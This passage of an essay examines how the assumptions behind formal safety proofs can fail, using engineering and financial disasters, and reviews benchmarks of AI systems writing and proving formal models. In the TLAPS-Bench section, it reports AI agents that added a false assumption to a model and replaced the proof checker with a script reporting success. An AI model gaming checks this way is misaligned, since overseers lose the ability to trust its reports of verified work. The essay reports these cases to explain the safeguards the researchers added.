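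Other ways of tightening a bound require more knowledge of people. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes all the space that other cars could occupy, then removes whatever would break the traffic rules. What remains is guaranteed to contain all legal driving, but a driver who runs a red light may be outside it. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) uses recorded walks to compute the set of places a pedestrian could reach. Using all the walks can make this set overly cautious, so it uses only those in which people were behaving as the pedestrian appears to be behaving now. If the software misclassifies her behaviour, she may walk out of the predicted set.

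A modeller can also take V from statistics. Mitsch and colleagues suggest, for example, a range of two standard deviations around the average speed, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 moves faster than the top of that range. In a corridor that 500 people use each day, that is about 11 people a day.

More ambitious specifications also require more knowledge. Passive safety lets the robot stop right in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", requires the robot to leave people enough room to stop. If someone walking at 2 metres per second takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, they cover another 2 metres before stopping. The robot then needs 5 metres instead of 3, and the modeller needs to know how quickly people react, including when they are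 distracted by their phones.

Proving that the robot will reach its destination is even harder, because someone could stand in its way forever. To prove that a robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. The safety requirement can be met without that assumption, even by a robot that never moves.

### Harm through a route nobody modelled

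A generous bound on a variable does not protect against harm that does not involve that variable. The corridor model contains positions and speeds, so it can represent a collision but not a robot carrying an infection from one ward to another. A stationary robot also counts as safe in the model, even if it is in front of a fire exit. Raising V from 2 to 10 metres per second would not address either problem.

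Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, reading a row of memory cells very rapidly can change the bits in a neighbouring row. Someone proving a program safe normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program writes there. A modeller could drop this assumption and let any bit change at any time, but then almost no program would be provably safe. To set a useful bound, someone has to study the hardware and find out which bits can change and how often.

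So over-approximation reduces the need for judgment about the values of variables much more than the need for judgment about which variables to include. The nurses and the fire officer could probably list most of the ways a hospital robot might do harm. It is much harder to list the ways an AI might do harm if it can invent new methods of attack.

### When the bound is too wide to use

Suppose an AI system sets interest rates, and the specification is that inflation next year must be between 0 and 4 per cent. Economists agree only that inflation will be between −1 and 5 per cent if rates don't change, and that each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by between 0 and 2 points. Whatever the system does, the range of possible inflation is at least 6 points wide, so it cannot fit within the 4-point band. The model may be true, but no action, including leaving rates alone,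 is guaranteed to meet the specification.

An ecosystem can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a fishery has 100,000 tonnes of fish, and the specification requires at least 80,000 at the end of the year. If biologists know only that the stock may shrink naturally by up to 20 per cent, the only safe catch is zero. If they can show that it never shrinks naturally by more than 5 per cent, boats can take about 15,800 tonnes at the start of the year. But showing that requires research into how the fish breed and die, which is the kind of work a simple bound was supposed to avoid.

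Bounds can also become too wide to be useful when a modeller combines them. If each of ten stages in a supply chain passes on between 90 and 110 per cent of the expected share of what it receives, the final amount may be anywhere from 35 to 259 per cent of the expected amount. Such extremes are very unlikely if the stages vary independently, but the modeller can't exclude them without knowing that a strike or a storm won't affect many stages at once.

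In other cases, the combined bound is wide because the modeller has left out a connection between the parts. Suppose two canals divide a river that carries 100 cubic metres of water a second. Each canal may carry anything from 0 to 100, so adding the separate bounds gives a total of 0 to 200, although the true total is always 100. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting a large proof among a system's components, with contracts that state how the components fit together. A contract stating that the two canals' flows add up to 100 would keep the total exact. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to techniques that can infer some contracts automatically for engineered systems, but an economy has no design from which to infer them.

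### Restricting the system or its surroundings

If the world is too unpredictable, designers can limit what the AI system does in it. If the hospital robot is limited to half a metre per second, it needs only 2.6 metres of clearance even from a sprinter, ignoring the robot's reaction time. Designers can also limit how long each guarantee has to last. Someone who moves at up to 2 metres per second stays within 2 metres of their starting point for one second, but could be 120 metres away after a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They also propose AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

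This approach suits machines with a narrow range of physical actions, such as robots, laboratory equipment and data-centre controls. It suits a chatbot less well because readers may act on its text in countless ways, and restricting the chatbot to harmless advice brings back the problem of defining harm.

Designers can also change the surroundings so that a simple bound holds. If the door at the end of the corridor stays locked until the robot stops, and nobody else is inside, the robot needs only its own one-metre braking distance. In a less restrictive example from Mitsch and colleagues, lane markings keep apart two robots that can see only straight ahead. This approach suits railways, warehouses and factories because one organisation controls the site. Public streets are harder to change, and an ocean can't be rebuilt. The changes can also cause harm, since a locked door may trap people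 in a fire.

### Comparing harm with doing nothing

In her programme thesis, Ammann writes that a specification can also set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This could help with economies and ecosystems because much of the uncertainty about them affects both sides of the comparison.

In the interest-rate example, inflation could be anywhere from −1 to 5 per cent if the system leaves rates alone. Raising rates by half a point would lower inflation by between 0 and 1 point. The system therefore cannot prove that inflation will stay between 0 and 4 per cent, but it can prove that the rise will not change inflation by more than 1 point. Other influences on prices cancel out of this comparison, provided that the rise does not alter them, for example by causing a bank to fail. Someone still has to justify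 the claim about the effect of interest rates, which is hard because economists cannot observe what inflation would have been if rates had stayed the same.

Medicine suits this approach better. A randomised trial compares similar patients with and without a treatment, so researchers can estimate the treatment's effect without a full model of the body. The estimate may still be wrong for patients unlike those in the trial.

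A limit on added harm also needs to cover all the system's decisions combined. If each decision is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, a thousand decisions together could add 100 points.

The modeller also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. This is fairly clear for a new drug or a proposed dam. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe, so a sensible baseline might be a backup controller that stops the car. If an AI system already runs a power grid, doing nothing could mean a blackout, and almost any action would look safe by comparison.

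## Failures in which the assumptions were wrong, not the arithmetic

The examples of the child beside the loudspeaker and the runner in the hospital corridor were invented, but real engineers and bankers have also calculated correctly from false assumptions. After the worst cases, investigators worked out what the model had assumed and who had doubted it. None of these models came with a formal proof, but a proof from the same assumptions would have been just as misleading. These cases are famous because they ended badly, and successful models don't get inquiries, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often modelling fails.

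### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, relied on deflection theory, which accounts for how a suspension bridge's cables shift under a load and help to carry it. Engineers used the theory to justify slimmer decks. Moisseiff took this further than anyone before him, with girders only 8 feet deep on a main span of 2,800 feet.

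On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist by up to 45 degrees each way, and most of the main span fell into the water. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of the three engineers on the federal board that investigated. The board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. But the designers had not realised that aerodynamic forces, which had wrecked shorter and lighter bridges, could affect such a large one.

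A static calculation balances the forces on a bridge that is standing still. Live Science explains that once the deck twisted, it met the wind at a different angle and absorbed more energy from it, so the twisting sustained itself. Suppose each twist is 5 per cent wider than the last. A twist of one degree then grows to 45 degrees in 78 cycles, which takes about six and a half minutes at the real deck's rate of 12 cycles a minute. The twisting can grow without the wind getting stronger, so checking the bridge against a stronger steady wind would not reveal the danger.

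The deck had moved up and down since its construction, and the owners were trying to control the motion, but they did not believe the bridge was unsafe. No one fully understood the phenomenon. The board included Theodore von Kármán, a leading expert on aerodynamics, yet even after the collapse it found no convincing evidence that aerodynamic instability had caused the vertical motion. Engineers have since proposed several explanations for the twisting.

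Predicting this failure might therefore have taken exceptional scientific ability, but engineers could have avoided it without that ability. The board had no doubt that they already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and it expected further research mainly to make such bridges cheaper. The replacement, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep.

### The wave at Fukushima

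The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station was on Japan's Pacific coast, and the ground around its first four reactors was 10 metres above the local reference level for the sea. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and batteries, and three reactors melted down. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the wave heights that the plant's operator TEPCO and others had estimated for the site.

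| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to 5.0 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: a magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4 to 10.2 m, with flooding up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: a repeat of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
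| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on tides and the seabed | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

The civil engineers' method modelled earthquake faults from the historical record and varied their properties to find a wave higher than any on record. But TEPCO had no record of a great earthquake in the part of the trench off Fukushima, so its official estimates left one out. A 2009 national hazard map had a similar weakness. It divided north-eastern Japan into five zones, did not consider a rupture across several of them, and expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0. Because the scale is logarithmic, its seismic moment, a measure of its size, was about 90 times larger than expected (10^(1.5 × 1.3)).

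TEPCO's first trial calculation in 2008 dropped the assumption about location. It used a government research body's 2002 conclusion that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. The flood level it predicted at the plant was almost exactly right, even though the real earthquake was about sixteen times larger. The model was wrong about the earthquake, but it would have been good enough for deciding where to put the generators.

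TEPCO raised its seawater pumps after the 2002 estimate and again after the 2009 one. It took no such action on the 2008 results, and told the council that the tsunami sources in the trial were unconfirmed and needed more study. The council found this lack of urgency puzzling. It listed fairly simple precautions, such as moving generators and batteries higher or sealing the entrances, but accepted that they might not have been enough.

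*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) was much harsher. The parliamentary commission called the disaster "manmade" and found that TEPCO had overlooked repeated warnings from researchers and used a biased probability calculation to justify doing nothing. New safety rules would have interfered with the plant's operation and weakened the company's position in lawsuits. The commission attributed the root causes to the organisations and their regulation, and explicitly not to any individual's competence.

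Japanese courts have disagreed about how much TEPCO's leaders could have known. In 2022, a district court found that making the main buildings watertight could have prevented the accident and would have taken about two years (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025. It held that TEPCO should have respected the government body's assessment, but that the assessment did not give sufficient grounds for urgent construction (Nuclear Engineering International, 2025). In a separate criminal case, Japan's Supreme Court called a tsunami of that size unforeseeable and upheld the acquittal of two executives (Newsday, 2025).

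These rulings concern personal liability, which requires more than a plausible danger. A cautious modeller can include an earthquake that nobody has confirmed, because leaving its location open adds no expense until someone has to pay for precautions. The nearby Onagawa plant shows that precautions could work. It was closer to the epicentre and was also hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its main buildings stood at 14.8 metres and its reactors shut down safely.

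### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A high reading from one of the two sensors was enough to trigger it. If the pilot reversed the adjustment and the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

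Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, immediately counteract the force on the controls, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. On this basis, it rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined the safety requirements that the system had to meet.

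Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In a real aircraft, a false reading from that sensor also sets off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose instead of the several that pilots in the air faced at once.

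On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, eventually switched off the electric tail adjustment, and landed safely. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directed pilots to use this procedure. But on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar fault apparently switched the electric adjustment off and later turned it back on. All 157 people on board died.

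Researchers at the FAA had already warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could hide the main failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found no method for calculating the probability of human error in a particular design, and found the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. Yet the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also points to commercial motives, with a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

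The proofs about ACAS X modelled the pilot as a delay and an acceleration. A modeller could have modelled the pilot's response to MCAS nondeterministically instead, allowing it to come late or not at all. The model would then have shown that one bad sensor could bring down the aircraft. Writing that model would have required an understanding of cockpits, but no new theory of human behaviour.

### Loans that default together

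Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold securities backed by large pools of loans. The value of such a security depends heavily on whether the loans are likely to default together. Banks estimated this with Gaussian copulas, a family of formulas that combine the separate probabilities of several events into a joint probability. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces the history of these formulas through interviews with 114 market participants.

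Suppose each of two loans has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If they are independent, the chance that both default is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The Gaussian copula instead gives each loan a hidden score drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loan defaults if its score is below −1.645, since 5 per cent of the curve lies below that point. The scores have a correlation ρ, and

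P(both default) = Φ₂(−1.645, −1.645; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the probability that two such scores both fall below the given values. If ρ is 0.3, this comes to about 0.71 per cent, nearly three times the figure for independent loans. If one loan defaults, the chance that the other does too is 0.71/5, or about 14 per cent.

The same correlation gives a weaker connection between rarer events:

| Chance that each loan defaults | Chance that both default | Chance of the second default, given the first |
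|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.056% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.0015% | 1.5% |

For any correlation below 1, the last column approaches zero as the events become more extreme. In a real crisis, the connection may grow stronger, because a nationwide fall in house prices or a deep recession hurts most borrowers at once.

In one rival to the copula model, 2 per cent of years bring a crisis. About 53 per cent of loans default in those years and about 4 per cent in all others. Both models give each loan a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and each pair a 0.71 per cent chance of both defaulting. But the rival gives a 2 per cent chance that at least half of a very large pool defaults, roughly 15 times the copula's figure of about 0.13 per cent. An investor who checked only single loans and pairs could not tell the models apart, and a more precise value of ρ would not remove this structural uncertainty.

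Specialists warned about the formula's limits, but Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, writes that people largely ignored them because the formula was making so much money. Salmon adds that managers who could have intervened often did not understand the mathematicians' arguments. Banks kept using the formula for other purposes after the crisis. Varma, in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well*, cites a finding by international banking supervisors that 83 per cent of the banks that used copulas to model operational risks, such as fraud, still chose the Gaussian one.

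Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, had made a similar mistake a decade earlier. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund made many bets on price differences between similar investments, relying on past data that suggested the bets would not all fail together. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, frightened investors around the world sold risky assets, and many of the fund's bets lost money at once. The fund held more than 25 dollars of assets for each dollar of its own capital, so a 4 per cent fall in their value could wipe out that capital. A group of banks had to rescue it that September.

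### Two errors that a computer could catch

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter failed in 1999 for a different reason, a mismatch in units. One program reported the thrusters' effect in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor. The orbiter approached Mars far too low and was lost. If both programs had declared their units, a simple automatic check would have found the mismatch without any knowledge of Mars.

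The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord in 1991 while engineers were testing it. Its designers had used well-established equations, but they divided part of the structure into pieces that were too large and badly shaped for an accurate solution. As a result, the calculation underestimated the shear stress in some walls by 47 per cent. Poorly designed reinforcement weakened the same area. A verified calculation would have included bounds on its numerical error, and with such large pieces those bounds would have been too wide to approve the walls.

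A formal check of the other cases would mostly have confirmed the mistake:

| Case | What went wrong | Likely result of a formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | The design theory omitted forces that the deck's motion produced | Approves the bridge under static loads |
| Fukushima Daiichi | The official estimates excluded a great earthquake nearby | Approves the defences against the design wave |
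| Boeing 737 MAX | The assessment assumed that pilots would respond promptly | Approves the hazard rating, unless the model allows a slow response |
| Gaussian copula | The formula made joint extreme losses too rare | Approves the calculated risk |
| Long-Term Capital Management | Past data understated how many bets could fail together | Approves the calculated risk |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Two programs used different units | Rejects the calculation |
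| Sleipner A | The numerical solution was inaccurate | Rejects the calculation if the check bounds numerical error |

Formal methods could still have helped with the copula. A theorem prover can confirm that the formula makes joint extremes vanishingly rare. Stating that property plainly might have prompted someone to ask whether real loans behave that way, though only evidence about loans could have answered the question.

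### Missing knowledge and ignored knowledge

These disasters differed in how much was known beforehand. At Tacoma Narrows, nobody had an adequate theory of how wind would twist such a bridge, although engineers knew that wind had destroyed smaller ones. At Fukushima, the operator's staff had produced a much better estimate of the tsunami height. Boeing could have drawn on published warnings about confusing alarms, and the banks on those about joint defaults.

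Where the knowledge already existed, a more capable modeller would probably have made little difference. An AI system that repeated TEPCO's 2008 calculation would have produced the same alarming number, and the executives would have had the same reasons to ask for another study. Long-Term Capital Management employed some of the world's most distinguished financial economists and still failed. These cases suggest that who reviews a model, and whether they gain or lose by accepting its result, matters at least as much as the modeller's ability. Tests, such as a simulator session with all the alarms switched on, might also have exposed some of the errors.

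However, the right warning is easier to recognise after a disaster. In 2008, TEPCO had tsunami estimates ranging from 4.7 to 10.2 metres, and respected institutions supported some of the low ones. A better seismologist might have found evidence strong enough to settle the disagreement. Two studies published before 2011 had suggested that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another, but Japanese disaster planners do not appear to have considered the studies.

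Acting on the highest estimate would have been right at Fukushima, but a company that did this for every hazard could spend enormous sums preparing for disasters that never happen. Deciding which warnings to act on also takes scientific judgment, even when others have already done the research.

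## How well AI systems formalize a system that has been described to them

After deciding what a model should cover, someone still has to write it in a formal language. Autoformalization means having an AI system do this from an informal description. Researchers have measured how well this works for physics problems described in words and for software whose code the AI can read. They have also measured how well AI systems prove theorems about existing models.

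### Twenty problems about motion

In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) asked an AI system to write 20 problems about moving objects, taken from undergraduate textbooks and problem sets, in differential game logic. This language extends the one used in the train and aircraft proofs by adding a second player, so a model can separate the controller's choices from those of an uncooperative environment.

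In one problem, an object covers the first half of a distance at speed v₀. It then spends half of the remaining time at speed v₁ and the other half at v₂. Its average speed is

v_avg = 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

Suppose the distance is 100 metres and the three speeds are 10, 4 and 6 metres per second. The first 50 metres take 5 seconds and the rest take 10, so the average is about 6.7 metres per second.

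The AI had to describe the motion, not find this formula. Its model had to include the three stages of the journey, the conditions for moving from one stage to the next, and a second object that makes the same journey at a constant speed v_avg. The controlling player wins if both objects cover the same distance in the same time.

A checking program worked backwards through the model to find which values of v_avg let that player win, then compared the result with the textbook answer. An AI could have cheated by using the answer as the winning condition and leaving out the motion, so the checker also required a minimum number of variables to change, two for this problem.

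Each model received a list of common syntax mistakes, up to four solved examples and three chances to repair errors. The researchers ran each problem five times and counted the best result. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 20 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 45 per cent, and o3, the company's best reasoning model at the time, solved 70 per cent. GPT-4o solved none of the problems without the solved examples.

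### A journey that takes no time

Kabra and colleagues use the journey problem to show how easily such a model can go wrong. Their first version set the half-distance to however far the object had travelled when the first stage ended. Nothing prevented each stage from lasting zero seconds, in which case both objects would stay at the start and meet every condition, whatever the value of v_avg. The checker exposed the error because the model allowed every average speed. The researchers corrected the model by setting the half-distance in advance and testing whether the object had covered it.

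The repaired model still disagreed with the textbook, whose answer holds only if the distance is not zero, v₀ is positive and v₁ + v₂ is positive. The textbook did not state these conditions, but the formal model needed them. For example, if v₁ is 4 and v₂ is −4, the object moves forwards and then back by the same amount, so it never completes the second half, but the formula gives an average speed of zero.

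None of the three AI systems solved the other six problems, mostly because of the checker's limits. For each problem, the best system wrote a model that might have been correct but was too complex to check, so the true success rate may be above 70 per cent.

One of the six involves three drones at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each flying towards the next. In ordinary coordinates, the equations contain square roots that the checker could not handle. But the triangle stays equilateral as it shrinks, and the distance between any two drones falls at 1.5 times their speed. If the sides are 30 metres and the drones fly at 10 metres per second, they collide after two seconds. A modeller who tracks this distance instead of the drones' positions gets a much simpler equation. The researchers suggest improving the checker and prompting AI systems to look for convenient representations, such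 as polar coordinates.

### Proofs about models that people wrote

The same group then studied proof. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, wrote five models and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a theorem to prove about each:

- a forest department can keep its predators and prey above minimum numbers;
- a train with air brakes and rolling resistance can stop in time;
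- a chemical reactor never overheats;
- a nuclear plant's coolant system absorbs enough heat without using too much coolant;
- two linked oscillators never exceed a limit on their combined displacement.

GPT-5 first worked out which player controlled what. It then proposed a proof, the theorem prover KeYmaera X reported where the proof failed, and GPT-5 summarised what it had learned before trying again. Each theorem got two rounds of four parallel runs, with a limit of $12 per round.

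GPT-5 proved all five theorems, while KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of past attempts, GPT-5 proved only two, so how they organised the work mattered as well as the AI's ability. A human expert had taken three days to prove the coolant theorem. GPT-5 proved it in both of its rounds, each time in under 50 minutes and for less than $7.

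The forest theorem uses the standard equations for predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

rate of change of x = ax − bxy

rate of change of y = dxy − gy

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. In GPT-5's proof, the department tops up both populations to these levels, after which the populations never change. For example, if the levels are 200 deer and 50 wolves, and the forest has 150 deer and 40 wolves, the department adds 50 deer and 10 wolves.

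The department can add animals but not remove them, so the strategy works only if neither population is already above its level. In the model, the numbers then stay constant forever. Nobody had asked GPT-5 whether the equations suited a real forest, where a good breeding season could push the deer population above 200 and the proof would no longer apply.

GPT-5 also designed controllers for the same five cases. The researchers removed some of the starting conditions from the models and described in words the strategy they wanted. GPT-5 had to work out which choices were safe and what had to be true at the start. With four runs and $10 for each case, it succeeded on four of the five. The coolant case used the whole $10, so it was probably the failure. An earlier tool solved none of the cases. The new tool solved two when it couldn't use GPT-5 for difficult proofs or choose which earlier step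 to revise.

For the train, GPT-5's instructions were to look for a solution that ignored rolling resistance and air brakes, because this was the cautious choice. In the 2022 freight-train study, the researchers had worked out themselves which forces a cautious model could leave out.

### Models of real software

Similar tests exist for software modeled in TLA+, a language for describing programs whose parts run at the same time, often on different computers. A TLA+ model lists variables, their starting values and the actions that change them. A model checker then explores the states these actions can reach and looks for any that break an invariant, a property that should always hold.

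In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write TLA+ models of eleven existing programs, ranging from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. One of the simplest is a spinlock, which lets only one part of a program use shared data at a time while the others keep trying to get access. A much harder one comes from Etcd, a database that cloud services use to store their settings. This program implements Raft, a procedure that lets Etcd's servers agree on a single list of changes even if some of them crash.

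Each TLA+ model receives four scores:

- syntax, for whether it is valid TLA+;
- runtime, for how many of its actions the model checker can execute without errors;
- conformance, for how many of the real program's recorded actions it reproduces;
- invariants, for how many required properties it satisfies.

All four AI systems in the 2025 study wrote models of the spinlock that ran and reproduced at least 80 per cent of the recorded actions. When given just the code and the task for Etcd, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model good enough to receive all four scores. It reproduced 8 per cent of the actions but satisfied 69 per cent of the required properties. With a tool that translated the code statement by statement, these scores rose to 15 and 92 per cent. So a model can satisfy almost every required property while describing the program badly, and a safety proof about such a model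 would be worth very little.

*Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional association of operating-systems researchers, reports the same team's tests of newer AI systems. Nearly all of these systems could write valid TLA+, but even the leading ones averaged only about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16 to 81 per cent, with Google's Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. The article also describes a finer conformance test that examines each recorded step separately, so the 2025 and 2026 figures may not be strictly comparable.

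Many of the errors came from following a textbook protocol instead of the actual system. When the team asked Claude to model Etcd, it largely reproduced the model in the original Raft paper and included little that was specific to Etcd. A Claude model of ZooKeeper, another program that coordinates servers, had a similar error in its elections. In ZooKeeper, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both. If two of five servers support A and a third switches from A to B, A has two votes, but the model can count three, which is enough to win.

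The same model also rejected any message from an election round later than the server's own, whereas the real program moves to the later round and then reads the message. Because the model left out something that happens in every election, a proof about it would not cover the real program. Adding behaviour that never happens, by contrast, can be a safe over-approximation.

The benchmark covers a narrow range of software. A blog review also called *SysMoBench* (2026) points out that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on servers reaching agreement or choosing a leader.

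### An agent that tests its models against the code

These averages describe language models working without much help. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for writing TLA+ that the benchmark's developers built. The agent normally uses Claude Opus 4.8 and needs no human guidance while it works. According to SIGOPS, it achieves full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark, although this result comes from the team that built both the agent and the benchmark.

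Specula reads the code, documents, bug reports and revision history to work out which properties the program should have. It writes a model that includes whatever those properties depend on, then runs the real program, records its behaviour, and corrects the model until it allows that behaviour. A model checker then looks for violations of the properties, and Specula tries to reproduce each one in the real code.

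This procedure can avoid the textbook mistakes. Raft normally requires servers to save a change to permanent storage before they treat it as final. The database MongoDB follows a version of Raft, but it can be set to save time by accepting a change once most servers hold it in memory. Specula found this decision in the revision history and wrote a weaker property to match.

Specula also has a rule to leave out details that no property depends on. For example, one program stores entries in a table that many processes can change at once, and the property to check is that no entry gets lost. Specula modelled the markers and pointers that keep track of entries, but omitted the formula that decides where in the table each one goes.

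The team ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, found 249 bugs, and reproduced all of them in the real code. It had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68. The team had previously spent months writing models of two systems by hand.

Cheng and colleagues consider choosing the right level of abstraction hard for people and AI alike, and doubt that the next generation of AI will remove the difficulty. Their own results suggest that a good procedure can replace much of the expert's judgment, at least where developers have left a record of what they intended. But finding 249 bugs does not show that the models are complete enough to prove a program has no others. Recordings cover only what the program did while it was being recorded. In one benchmark run, an operation on a lock had no data because the program never used it.

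### Proofs about software models

For proof, the closest counterpart is a November 2026 benchmark from an overlapping team. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*, gave AI systems existing TLA+ models and asked them to prove or disprove 70 properties. An AI system scored a success if at least one of three attempts passed an automatic proof checker. These are the results at the highest reasoning effort, with the cost of all three attempts:

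| AI system | Properties proved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 (44.3%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | $31 |

In Etcd, two servers never lead in the same term, the period that follows an election. The proof depends on two other facts, that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities of five servers share at least one server, so for two servers to lead in the same term, a shared server would have to vote twice. The AI has to find such facts itself and prove that every action preserves them. About 70 per cent of the failed attempts were incomplete proofs, often because the AI had not found strong enough facts.

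Choosing a good abstraction matters here too. For ZooKeeper, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines about messages and stored data without proving that each period has only one leader. GPT-6 Astra proved it by treating both recorded votes and certain messages in transit as claims of support for a leader. But a poor abstraction in a proof only wastes effort, because the checker rejects a proof that doesn't work.

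The checker needs protection, however. One AI agent added a false assumption to the ZooKeeper model, from which anything can be proved. Another replaced the proof checker with a short script that reported success. The researchers therefore made the models and properties read-only and graded every proof with a clean copy of the checker. They could not have locked the assumptions if the AI's task had been to write the model, because that task includes choosing them.

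While preparing the benchmark, the researchers also found 46 issues in the models themselves and fixed 35 of them. In one MongoDB model, a single transaction that used two routers could read data from two different points in time. Earlier checks had missed this because they included only one router.

### Comparing model writing with proof writing

| Language | Writing the model | Proving properties of a given model |
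|---|---|---|
| Differential game logic | 14 of 20 problems (o3) | 5 of 5 theorems (GPT-5) |
| TLA+ | About 46% average conformance for language models alone; a full score for Specula | 31 of 70 properties (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

The studies used different AI systems and different problems, and the researchers decided how hard the problems would be, so the results don't establish that proof is the easier task in physics and the harder one in software. The TLAPS-Bench team removes properties from its test set once AI systems can prove them easily, and most of the other 195 properties in its collection belong to models it retired in this way. The hybrid-system theorems were hard for older tools, but there were only five of them.

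The scores also measure different things. A proof either passes or fails, whereas a model with 46 per cent conformance is partly right. Such a model may be a useful draft but may not be adequate for a safety proof.

The results give some evidence about the level of ability required. o3, which formalized most of the textbook problems, was far behind the most capable models by late 2026. Specula's agent used a leading commercial model, but much of its improvement over language models alone came from testing each draft against the program.

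Such testing is easier for software because the code specifies the system exactly, and the agent can run it repeatedly and record every variable. Kabra and colleagues note that engineers can similarly compare a physical model's predictions with measurements from test runs. But sensors have errors, and engineers can't test a train under every combination of slope, load and weather.

In most of these tests, people had also made the difficult choices beforehand. The researchers reworded the journey problem so that it already mentioned the second object moving at constant speed, and the AI did not have to decide whether air resistance mattered. SysMoBench's instructions for the spinlock list the actions the model must include and the details it should omit. An AI that describes the system more coarsely than the recordings do may lose marks even when the simplification is sensible.

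Specula makes more of these choices itself, but it works from code, comments and bug reports in which programmers have explained what they wanted. Someone modelling a fishery can read what biologists have written about fish, but has no source code to test the model against.

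## How well AI systems find a model for themselves

In the tests of formalization, someone had already described the motion or written the code. An AI system modeling an unfamiliar virus has no such description, so it must choose what to measure, run experiments and find equations that account for the results. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks to test this ability, mostly simulated worlds whose laws are hidden from the AI.

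### Propose, fit, criticize, revise

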